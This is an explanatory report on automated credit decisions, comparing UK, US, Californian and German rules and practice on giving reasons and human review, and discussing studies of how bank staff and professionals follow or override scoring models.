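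The sensitive categories do not include sex, age, income or address. The legal scholar Sargeant objects in *Mind the Gap* that discrimination often arises from ordinary data that stand in for other characteristics. For example, a model that gives lower scores to people who have taken career breaks can disadvantage women without using any sensitive data.

Banks also must not base solely automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a list of pre-approved purposes that includes preventing crime. A bank that automatically freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud must therefore weigh the effect on customers.

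The Act creates no opt-out. A customer can use the GDPR's older right to object when a bank relies on legitimate interests to process their data, but the bank may continue if it has compelling grounds.

### When a person is meaningfully involved

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act does not define "meaningful", which leaves much to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority.

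According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person should review the decision before the bank applies it, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limitations. A token signature would not meet these requirements, which apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough either.

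The ICO does not consider software to be making a decision when it merely applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A bank's 10% risk threshold should not qualify as such a rule in the credit card applicant's case, because the software had to evaluate her to arrive at 12%. The bank would have a stronger argument with a flat minimum income. If the software rejected her only because her recorded income was below 29,000 pounds, the bank could claim that it owed her none of the safeguards, even though the recorded figure was out of date.

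The guidance covers more than refusals. The ICO says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, so the customer may be entitled to a review. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act, restricts the equivalent rules for the police to adverse decisions. Article 22A has no such restriction, so a customer whom software approves for a card with a very low credit limit could also have grounds for a review.

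Sargeant sees a considerable risk that firms will add a token human step to escape the safeguards. Employers already seem to misjudge how automated their decisions are. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many described their recruitment tools as decision support when, in the ICO's view, often nobody was meaningfully involved. But companies had more to gain from a token step under the old law, when it let them avoid a ban. Now it would only spare a bank the work of explaining and reviewing its decisions.

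If an employee seriously weighs the file and refuses the card, the new UK safeguards do not apply. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive would still give the applicant a review.

Article 22D also lets ministers declare, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, that certain kinds of decision do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to decide whether token signatures count.

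### The four safeguards

A bank whose software makes a significant decision alone must give the customer information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The bank may do all this after the refusal. This arrangement fits reasonably well with the Bank of England's doubts about human-in-the-loop checks, because the bank has to provide a reviewer only when a customer asks for one.

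The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) goes into more detail than the Act. The bank must explain the particular decision without waiting for the card applicant to ask, and repeating its privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, the ICO suggests that an applicant might need to know which data the bank processed, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. The period would be especially useful to the card applicant because it would show her that the bank had used last year's income.

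The reviewer should have access to the original data and the authority to change the decision, and should consider any new evidence, such as a new payslip. The HKMA left open whether a reviewer should consider such evidence. The bank must respond within a month, or within three months if the case is complex.

The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions. Frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system, but a low rate does not prove that it works well.

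#### Guidance that is still a draft

The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance on automated decisions (ICO, 2026) closed on 29 May. In *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold &amp; Porter expected the final text that summer, but the ICO's own timetable, in *Technology*, gives winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

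A statutory code should follow in 2027. Arnold & Porter expect it to carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account. In the meantime customers may be confused, because in July 2026 the ICO was still telling the public, in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, that they could often prevent automated processing.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ICO's priorities for automated decisions are recruitment and public services, not lending. *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints. A bank that gives vague explanations may therefore face little risk of a fine.

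### Do the safeguards give her real reasons?

Sargeant's main criticism is that the Act removes limits on what firms may do and instead requires them to follow procedures. A bank can inform the customer, hear her and review her case, then uphold a refusal that the old law might have barred it from automating. Members of the House of Lords repeatedly raised the related concern that people might receive general information when they needed a personal explanation to exercise their rights.

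The government replied that Article 22C provides "comprehensive safeguards" and increases transparency and accountability. According to Sargeant, it also conceded that the reforms would probably lead to more automated decisions and could result in discrimination, but considered this risk proportionate to the economic benefit.

The Act's wording supports the critics, because a bank could read "information about decisions" as permission to send every refused applicant the same paragraph. The ICO's draft guidance supports the government, because it requires a concise rationale for the decision about the specific person. If the final guidance keeps this requirement and the ICO enforces it, the objection about general information would be much weaker. Sargeant's broader objection would remain, because explaining a decision well does not limit what the bank may automate.

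Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue for a statutory right to the criteria and weightings that banks use. Their surveys found public support for a right to an explanation after an unsuccessful application. But weightings can be too general to show an applicant which factor led to her refusal. The article gives the example of the FICO score, an American credit score in which repayment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit for 10% each.

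Sargeant would prefer a US-style right to reasons for every credit refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### The American adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a federal law against discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses the application, the notice must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. Miller's *Balancing Act* explains that the duty also covers closing a credit account or refusing a higher credit limit. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so nobody has to establish how much an employee contributed.

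The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the regulation's official commentary, quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Berlin bank's general remarks about its scoring would also have broken this rule.

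The notice can still be brief. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It does not have to tell her what income it recorded or what income would have been enough. The European Court's test in Dun & Bradstreet is more demanding, because the person must be able to understand how the company used her data.

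Lenders also have some choice of reasons. The commentary accepts a comparison of the applicant's points on each factor with the average of those who barely passed, or with the average of all applicants. These can give different answers:

| | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 22 | 40 |

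The applicant is weakest on income when compared with those who barely passed (15 points behind), but weakest on time in her job when compared with all applicants (25 points behind). A notice that listed both would solve the problem. If the bank named only time in her job, she might wait another year when she could have sent a payslip.

If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the bank to name the credit bureau, and she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. The bureau then generally has 30 days to investigate. This gives her a review of the data, but the bank does not have to reconsider its decision.

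#### Two circulars, both withdrawn

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA against large banks, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. When it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on complex models, the CFPB announced that lenders using them still owed specific reasons. In the 2023 circular, it warned against relying on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms. As Miller explains, a lender that ticks the closest available reason breaks the law if that reason is not the real one.

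Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular departed from the law and created uncertainty. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal probably changed the legal duties very little. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the instructions for the sample forms already tell lenders to add common reasons that are missing from the checklist. The official commentary, as quoted by the CDIA, a credit bureau trade association, requires the actual reasons even if an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But lenders no longer have a clear federal statement that using a complicated model does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and they may reasonably expect less enforcement.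 Applicants can sue on their own, though few would do so over one refused credit card.

In November 2025 the CFPB also proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on discrimination, but not to those on notices. One change would end liability under ECOA for policies that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate. A woman who learned from her notice that a career break had counted against her would then find it harder to use that information to challenge the decision.

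### California's opt-out and its gap

In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules that look much like an opt-out for bank customers. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including those on loans and bank accounts. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use automated decision technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

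Hong Kong's circular also allows a bank to offer a review instead of an opt-out, but only where the bank cannot offer the opt-out. A Californian business can choose to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out even if it could offer the opt-out, but a human must review the appeal.

Most bank customers will get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, however, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes what banks collect from people who apply for personal loans or cards. The exemption applies to the data and not to the bank as a whole, so a bank that uses software to reject job applicants may have to offer them an opt-out or an appeal, but it doesn't have to offer either to someone it refuses a credit card.

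### Reasons without a review: the Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only point to the algorithm. After his complaint spread, her limit went up.

New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank could explain its decisions by lawful factors such as credit scores and debt. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

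Better explanations would have kept some customers from suspecting sexism, and could have shown customers what to improve before asking again. But they would not have required the bank to reconsider anyone's credit limit. Heinemeier Hansson's wife got a higher limit after he complained to a large audience, which most customers cannot do.

### One applicant in two countries

Suppose a bank requires an income of at least 29,000 pounds or dollars. It refuses the card applicant because it has recorded her income as 24,000, although she now earns 31,000.

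| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must the bank give her reasons? | Yes, if software alone decided | Yes, whoever decided |
| How specific must they be? | Specific to her case, according to the ICO's draft | The principal factors, without saying how they counted |
| Can she have a person review the refusal? | Yes, if software alone decided | No general right |
| Do the same rules cover a frozen current account? | Yes, if software alone decided and the effect is serious | No, ECOA covers only credit |

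Suppose a bank refuses a woman's card application because it relied on last year's income, which is out of date. If software alone made the decision, a British bank should tell her that it used last year's figure. She can then send a payslip, and a reviewer has a month to respond. An American bank may give only "income" as its reason. If she guesses that its figure is old, she can apply again with the right one and perhaps get the card within minutes, faster than any review. Otherwise, she may conclude that she earns too little.

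Human review matters more when the data are correct but the model gives them the wrong weight. Suppose a bank has a credit card applicant's current income, but its model lowers her score because she spent several months on parental leave. In the United States, a new application would go through the same model and probably fail again. In the United Kingdom, a reviewer could accept her explanation and approve the card, or could trust the model and uphold the refusal.

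The British applicant would have no right to reasons or a review under the 2025 Act if an employee had seriously considered her file before refusing her application. She could complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms free of charge. The American applicant would receive the same notice as before.

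## Where staff intervene in German consumer lending

A right to human review helps an applicant only if the reviewer can add something to what the software did. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied where employees of German lenders do this. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then 13 interviews with 19 people about consumer loans of up to about a million euros. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to IT. The other nine came from SCHUFA, the financial supervisor BaFin, consumer advice, debt counselling, research and law.

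The study describes lending as these people see it. It has no figures on how often employees change a decision or how often they are right, and it does not compare human review with full automation.

### The traffic light

The bank's software combines the bank's own data, such as income, spending and account history, with an external credit score, usually SCHUFA's, and then shows a green, yellow or red light. Managers set the rules that determine which light appears, so they make much of the decision before anyone applies.

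The front-desk employee generally approves the loan if the system shows green and rejects it if the system shows red. Employees can look up the score, but the system doesn't display it by default and they seldom check. The team's longer German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), adds that someone more senior re-examines a red case only if the front desk flags it as an exception or the customer expressly asks.

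When the result is yellow, the case goes to a risk analyst, and the front-desk employee can add a non-binding recommendation. The analyst sees the software's rating and everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse it despite a good one. Analysts usually decide one or two cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible.

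Few banks could afford to have each analyst review only one or two small loans a day. If a bank received 1,000 applications a day and 10% were rated yellow, meaning unclear, it would need 50 to 100 analysts. A lender that earns 500 euros on a repaid loan of 5,000 euros cannot spend half a day on each unclear case, so analysts probably review small loans much faster.

HIIG's project page, *human in the loop*, dates the fieldwork to May to September 2024. The interviewees said that the software follows fixed if-then rules and does not use machine learning. By contrast, 10 of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used AI for credit scoring, though the ECB had chosen banks that used AI. The difference affects what a yellow light means. In a rule-based system, a manager has decided in advance which kinds of case need a person. A machine-learning model can instead refer cases where its estimate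 is uncertain.

Some employees did not know which kind of system they had. René Stephan, who advises business customers at HypoVereinsbank, told the researchers he was unsure whether the automated process was AI. An employee who believes the software has learned from thousands of borrowers has less reason to question a refusal that comes from a simple rule.

### What staff add, for better and worse

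Stephan gave two examples of applications the software could not handle. One involved parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage, which he had not expected the bank to grant. A colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The other involved a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance payment. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the software would register only that he had no income.

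In the second case, the employee needed no special intuition, because the size of the severance payment and the start date of the pension are facts that a bank could add to its form. But a bank could not foresee every such situation, and an employee can handle the ones it missed. The cases are one adviser's recollections, and the study does not report whether the borrowers repaid.

Stephan also described how experience can mislead. He often hears colleagues in the credit department turn down a customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector. One default is very weak evidence that a sector is risky. If each borrower in a sector has a 4% risk of default, and defaults are independent, a bank that has made 25 loans there has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. An analyst who then avoids the sector refuses people whose 4% risk is well below a 10% threshold.

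Other refusals have even less basis. Duygu Damar-Blanken, a financial researcher whom Züger and colleagues interviewed, recalled a lender's representative saying that his bank turns down consumer loans if the employee has a bad gut feeling, even when everything looks good. This gives the applicant nothing to rebut, whereas she could at least dispute a claim about her sector.

Pay and fear of blame also influence these judgments. An employee whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason to approve doubtful cases, and one who fears consequences for a bad loan may be less willing to override the software.

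### Nine roles and two additions

The table gives a banking example of each of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, adapts a result to individual circumstances or counters bias | An analyst notices that the software read a monthly income as an annual one |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Staff process loans by hand during a breakdown |
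| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | An adviser explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treats the customer as a person and not as a data record | An employee listens to her account before deciding |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | A manager takes responsibility for the scoring rules |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the bank did something about the risks of automation | An employee signs refusals without reading them |
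| Friction | Slows the process down | A large transfer waits until an employee approves it |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | The bank retains loan officers to avoid redundancies |
| Interface | Helps the customer use the system | An adviser fills in the form with the applicant |

An employee who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains a decision only needs to understand it. When the light is red, a German front-desk employee can change the result only by persuading someone else to look again, and she can hardly explain it if she has not seen the score.

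Züger and colleagues propose two changes to the list. One is to widen the resilience role. Crootof and colleagues had in mind a person who steps in when a system breaks down, but software that shows a yellow light is working as intended when it passes a case to staff because it has no clear answer.

The other change is a new role, special case handling, in which an employee recognises that the software cannot process a case properly and deals with it another way. This overlaps with the corrective role, which already includes adapting a result to someone's circumstances, but it draws attention to who has to notice the problem. When the result is yellow, the software flags the case. The man with the severance payment had a recorded income of zero and would have got a clear refusal, so he depended on an employee who knew his plans.

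### Forms with no room for an explanation

Online applications make such cases harder to notice. Stephan complained that many websites and apps have no space for free text, so applicants cannot add information the bank didn't ask for.

A later human review may not fix this. Suppose the man with the severance payment applies online and truthfully enters an income of zero. An employee who reviews the refusal sees the same zero. She would need to know about his pension for her review to be useful, but the form left it out and she has no reason to ask.

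Züger and colleagues observe that online applicants increasingly become the human in the loop themselves, because nobody else is there to spot a mistake or an unusual situation. Their interviewees often named input errors as an obstacle to getting a loan. Branch employees can prevent many of these errors, which is one reason the researchers want banks to keep people available for applicants who struggle with the technology.

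A free-text box would help only if somebody read it. A bank could instead let applicants tick a box if they expect their income to change within a year, and turn a red light yellow if they do. The man would then reach an analyst even though the software's confidence was high. The card applicant whose income fell last year might reach one too, if the box also covered recent changes. The bank would have to pay for extra reviews, because some applicants would tick the box without good reason.

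### Referring only the uncertain cases

Züger and colleagues regard the yellow light as good practice that other fields could copy. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. *Unequal Uncertainty*, their paper, analyses a hypothetical lending model under British law and compares two ways of involving a person. In selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the lender's employee decides without it. In selective friction, the employee sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. The German system is closer to friction because the analyst sees the rating, but it also moves the applicant into a slower process, as abstention does.

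They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a default probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and has a maximum of 1 when the default probability $p$ is 50%. The bank intervenes when entropy reaches a level it has chosen. At a level of 0.8, the bank would flag default probabilities between about 24% and 76%.

This measure works poorly for lending if the bank's threshold is far below 50%. The card applicant's estimated risk of 12% has an entropy of only 0.53, so she gets no flag even though she is two percentage points from approval. Entropy is also the same for an estimate of 12% based on thousands of similar borrowers and one based on 30, although the second is much less reliable.

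#### Four outcomes of a flagged loan application

Sargeant and colleagues work through what can happen when the employee sees a flagged prediction.

| Uncertain prediction | Employee's response | Outcome | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees | Loan refused | She ignores the flag, and any bias in the model passes into the decision |
| Low risk | Overrides | Loan refused | Prejudice or distrust of the flag costs the applicant her loan |
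| Low risk | Agrees | Loan granted | She accepts the prediction uncritically, and the borrower later defaults |
| High risk | Overrides | Loan granted | Her optimism is mistaken, and the borrower later defaults |

Supporters of human review hope that staff will correct the model's mistakes. An applicant who has recently moved to Germany may look risky because the model's training data includes few people like her, and an employee who examines her employment contract can correct that assessment.

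The researchers worry most about employees overriding low-risk predictions. For example, the model might rate the same applicant as low risk but flag the prediction because her credit history is short. The employee might then mistake the flag for a warning about the applicant rather than the model, and refuse the loan. The software alone would have approved it, and the mistake is as hard to detect as any other wrongful refusal.

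Overriding flagged approvals can harm a group even if the employee has no prejudice against it. Suppose the model predicts low risk for 1,000 applicants with long credit histories and 1,000 with short ones, and flags 100 of the first group and 300 of the second. If the employee overrides one in five flagged approvals in each group, she refuses 20 people with long histories and 60 with short ones.

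Sargeant and colleagues support their pessimism with a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined bail judges, although Sargeant and colleagues describe it as evidence on lenders' overrides. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, also studied bail and found something close to the harmful override. Lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

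These results make harmful overrides plausible in lending but do not show how common they are. A German risk analyst with half a day and a full file may do better than a judge. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, suggests that the judges who outperformed the algorithm in a sample of 62 may have done so because they were better at picking out the relevant parts of the additional information.

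### When referral helps

Whether referral makes decisions more accurate depends on how good the reviewer is at exactly the cases that she receives. Let $q$ be the share of a group's applications that the bank refers, $m$ the share of these that the model would decide correctly, and $h$ the share that the reviewer decides correctly. Referral changes the group's overall accuracy by

$$q(h-m).$$

Suppose the bank refers 10% of applicants with long credit histories and 30% of those with short ones, and the model would be right in 65% of the referred cases in each group. A reviewer who is right in 75% of these cases raises overall accuracy by 1 percentage point for the first group and 3 points for the second. A reviewer who is right in only 60% lowers it by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Review therefore affects accuracy more for applicants with short histories, whether reviewers are more or less accurate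 than the model, and this group faces more delays either way.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when unsure generally improves its average accuracy on the remaining cases, but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Abstention can work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups to begin with. A bank should therefore check the model's accuracy on the remaining cases separately for each group.

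The reviewer is more likely to do better than the model if she has information it lacked, such as a severance agreement, and enough time to use it. She also needs to know what a flag means, and flags must be rare enough that she still takes them seriously. The model's probabilities should be accurate within each group, because otherwise the bank flags people because of an error it could have fixed in the model.

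Sargeant and colleagues think making reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping. Requiring documentary evidence for overrides would be most useful when an employee wants to refuse someone the model rated as low risk, since it would block refusals based on a gut feeling or one old default.

British banks have a legal reason to take such care. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the bank cannot justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think friction is easier to defend than abstention because it keeps the prediction and does not send some applicants through a separate process. A bank that adds a reviewer to escape the safeguards for solely automated decisions could still face a discrimination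 claim if the reviewer's overrides fall mostly on one group.

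## The European Commission's experiment with bank and hiring professionals

Sargeant and colleagues worried that bank staff would override a model in ways that disadvantage one group. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested something close to this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from retail banking and half from human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that they took little notice of AI advice, whether or not the AI used gender and nationality. Even so, the biased AI shifted their choices somewhat toward its bias.

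### A loan game with real applicants

The researchers wanted the decisions to affect real people, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant decided how much to repay if a banker lent them 100 points (worth 4.30 euros) and the loan grew to 300. They could repay anything from 0 to 300 points, and chose 108 on average. As a test of job performance, they also had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and averaged 61.

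The researchers used these results to train models to predict whether an applicant would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers called an interview. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. The researchers had first tried a more sophisticated correction for bias, but it did not protect both characteristics at once.

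That summer, 705 bankers and 706 human resources professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. Each banker received what one of her chosen applicants repaid, so she had a reason to choose well.

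### One pair on the screen

The AI graded each characteristic, and the applicant as a whole, on a five-step scale from a double minus to a double plus. In a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, give this example from the hiring version with the generic AI:

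| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | ++ | Female | −− |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | ++ | High | ++ |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| Overall | | + | | − |

The AI puts applicant A two grades above applicant B, mostly because he is a German man. Apart from gender and nationality, they differ only in their grade for age. Someone who wanted to correct for the bias could see this on the screen. Most bank employees cannot see this much of how their own software works.

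### How often they followed the AI

When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had expected them to follow it more.

The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the second might think the professionals usually followed the AI's recommendations. Most of them showed something closer to algorithm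 aversion than to the automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act warns overseers about.

Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money. The table compares how well their chosen applicants performed with how well the AI's preferred applicants would have performed.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
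| Sums solved by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better with AI than without it, and their choices were not significantly better than random selection in either case. They still reported being fairly confident in those choices.

These results also allow a rough estimate of whether such reviewers remove more errors than they add. The researchers don't report what share of wrong or right recommendations people rejected. But the professionals rejected about 45% of the strongest recommendations, and their earnings suggest that they were hardly more likely to reject bad advice than good. If they rejected 45% of both, their review would help only when the AI was wrong more than half the time. With an AI that is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, such a reviewer would correct 9 errors and add 36.

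Bank staff probably would not overturn as many as 45% of correct recommendations, because they would have more information and more at stake than the people in this experiment, who typically gave up about 10 points, or 43 cents, by ignoring the generic lending AI. The experiment is better evidence that experienced people can override an AI often and still choose poorly which recommendations to override.

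### What happened to women and Italians

Without AI, the professionals as a whole slightly favoured women, choosing the woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 times in 100. They also slightly favoured Germans. When analysed separately, the bankers showed no significant preference by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income.

With the fair AI, the professionals no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they favoured men instead, according to the conference paper. The detailed results in the full report are more cautious and show this reversal most clearly among male professionals. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Both documents report these shifts for bankers and recruiters combined, so it is uncertain how far the gender result applies to bankers.

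People who mostly ignored the AI were still influenced by it, and a small influence on each choice is enough to move an average that was close to even. Suppose one banker would choose the woman in 54 of 100 mixed pairs and another in 47. If the generic AI's grades make each of them 6 percentage points less likely to choose a woman, the figures fall to 48 and 41. Both bankers still reject the AI's advice in many cases, and the gap between them is still 7 points.

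Gaudeul and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Before the choices began, they asked participants which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. People who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this influence was about as strong with either AI as without one. The fair AI therefore did not stop people from acting on their preferences. German professionals, for instance, still tended to choose against Italians when they used it.

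This explanation doesn't account for why the average tilt towards women disappeared, since the fair AI gave no grade for gender. Perhaps people took the missing grade as a sign that gender should not count, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. The gender results support this, since the AI favoured men and influenced men more than women. The nationality results are harder to interpret because the AI's preference for Germans has a larger effect on Italian professionals in one passage of the full report and on German professionals in another.

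#### Could a fair AI make discrimination worse?

The researchers set out to test the work of the economist Khan, who argued that even an unbiased AI could help a biased person discriminate. For example, a lender might choose a woman over a man only if he expects her to repay at least 20 points more. Suppose she would repay 110 points and the man 100. With an accurate AI, the lender sees a difference of 10 points and chooses the man. Without it, he has to guess, and if he guesses 120 for her and 95 for him, he chooses the woman.

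The experiment found no sign of this effect, because participants' preferences influenced their choices no more with the AI than without it. But Khan's argument applies only if the lender uses the AI's estimates, and these professionals hardly did. It could still apply in a bank where staff trust the model.

### What the professionals said afterwards

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews, and seven later joined group discussions. They were generally positive about AI at work. They trusted it most to process data, less to guide a decision and least to judge soft qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview.

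When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, participants tended to side with the employer. One interviewee from finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy, and most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. The participants were volunteers and may not be typical, but their answers suggest that a bank cannot rely on employees' own sense of fairness to correct software it has told them to use.

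The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether its recommendations had proved correct. People from finance in particular said they would trust an AI more after seeing its past recommendations checked against results.

Many participants believed they were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. One, for example, considered a man's age, nationality and education together to guess at his career. They assumed the AI judged each characteristic separately, but the models could take combinations into account. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that the screen encouraged this mistake by showing a separate grade for each characteristic. An explanation that simplifies a model can therefore give staff a poor reason to override it.

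The professionals' self-reports were also a poor guide to what they did. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it. Those who had used the fair AI rated it no fairer than others rated the generic one, although the researchers had told everyone which kind they had. A bank that wants to know how its staff use a model should look at their decisions instead of using a questionnaire.

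### How far this applies to real lending

Repaying a loan in the game was voluntary, so repayment measured generosity or a sense of obligation, whereas real borrowers often default because they lose their job or fall ill. Bankers used to reading account statements could not use that skill, because they had no payment history to examine, and they had nobody to telephone. Participants complained about the choice of characteristics. It is therefore not very surprising that they did no better than chance, and real loan officers might do much better.

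The task also seems to have been hard to understand. Of the 1,512 people who entered the banking version, 558 failed the comprehension questions and could not continue. Some of those who passed may have ignored the AI because they were confused or not very interested, which would look the same in the data as algorithm aversion.

In the experiment, one of the two applicants always lost, whereas a bank deciding on single applications can approve both if both are below its risk threshold. The researchers also never paired applicants whose overall grades were more than two steps apart. A bank employee who sees a clear refusal might follow it far more often than 55% of the time.

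The earnings may overstate the AI's advantage. Because the researchers had only 528 applicants, they used all of them for training and kept no separate test set. They checked the models by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and they acknowledge that the models may perform worse on new people. The professionals chose among applicants from the same group. If the models had already learned from those applicants' results, following the AI would look more profitable than it would be with new applicants.

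The fair AI was fair only in that it did not use gender or nationality directly. Experts at one of the project's workshops pointed out that income and education can partly stand in for both. The professionals could still see each applicant's gender and nationality, so they could act on them regardless of what the AI recommended.

Finally, both AIs were predictive models that displayed short grades, so the results may not carry over to generative AI, which can write a persuasive paragraph arguing for a refusal.

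### Other evidence on selective reliance

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment with bank staff yet, but other studies suggest that people's reliance on AI varies widely. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased AI picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they had chosen candidates from different groups equally often. The AI's influence was much stronger than in the Commission's experiment, so 55% should not be taken as a typical rate.

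Some of this variation may depend on whether the advice fits what people already think. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers tended to follow AI advice that matched their professional intuition. They also cite a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh add that people may feel little guilt about following a biased algorithm because they see it as an authority that carries the responsibility.

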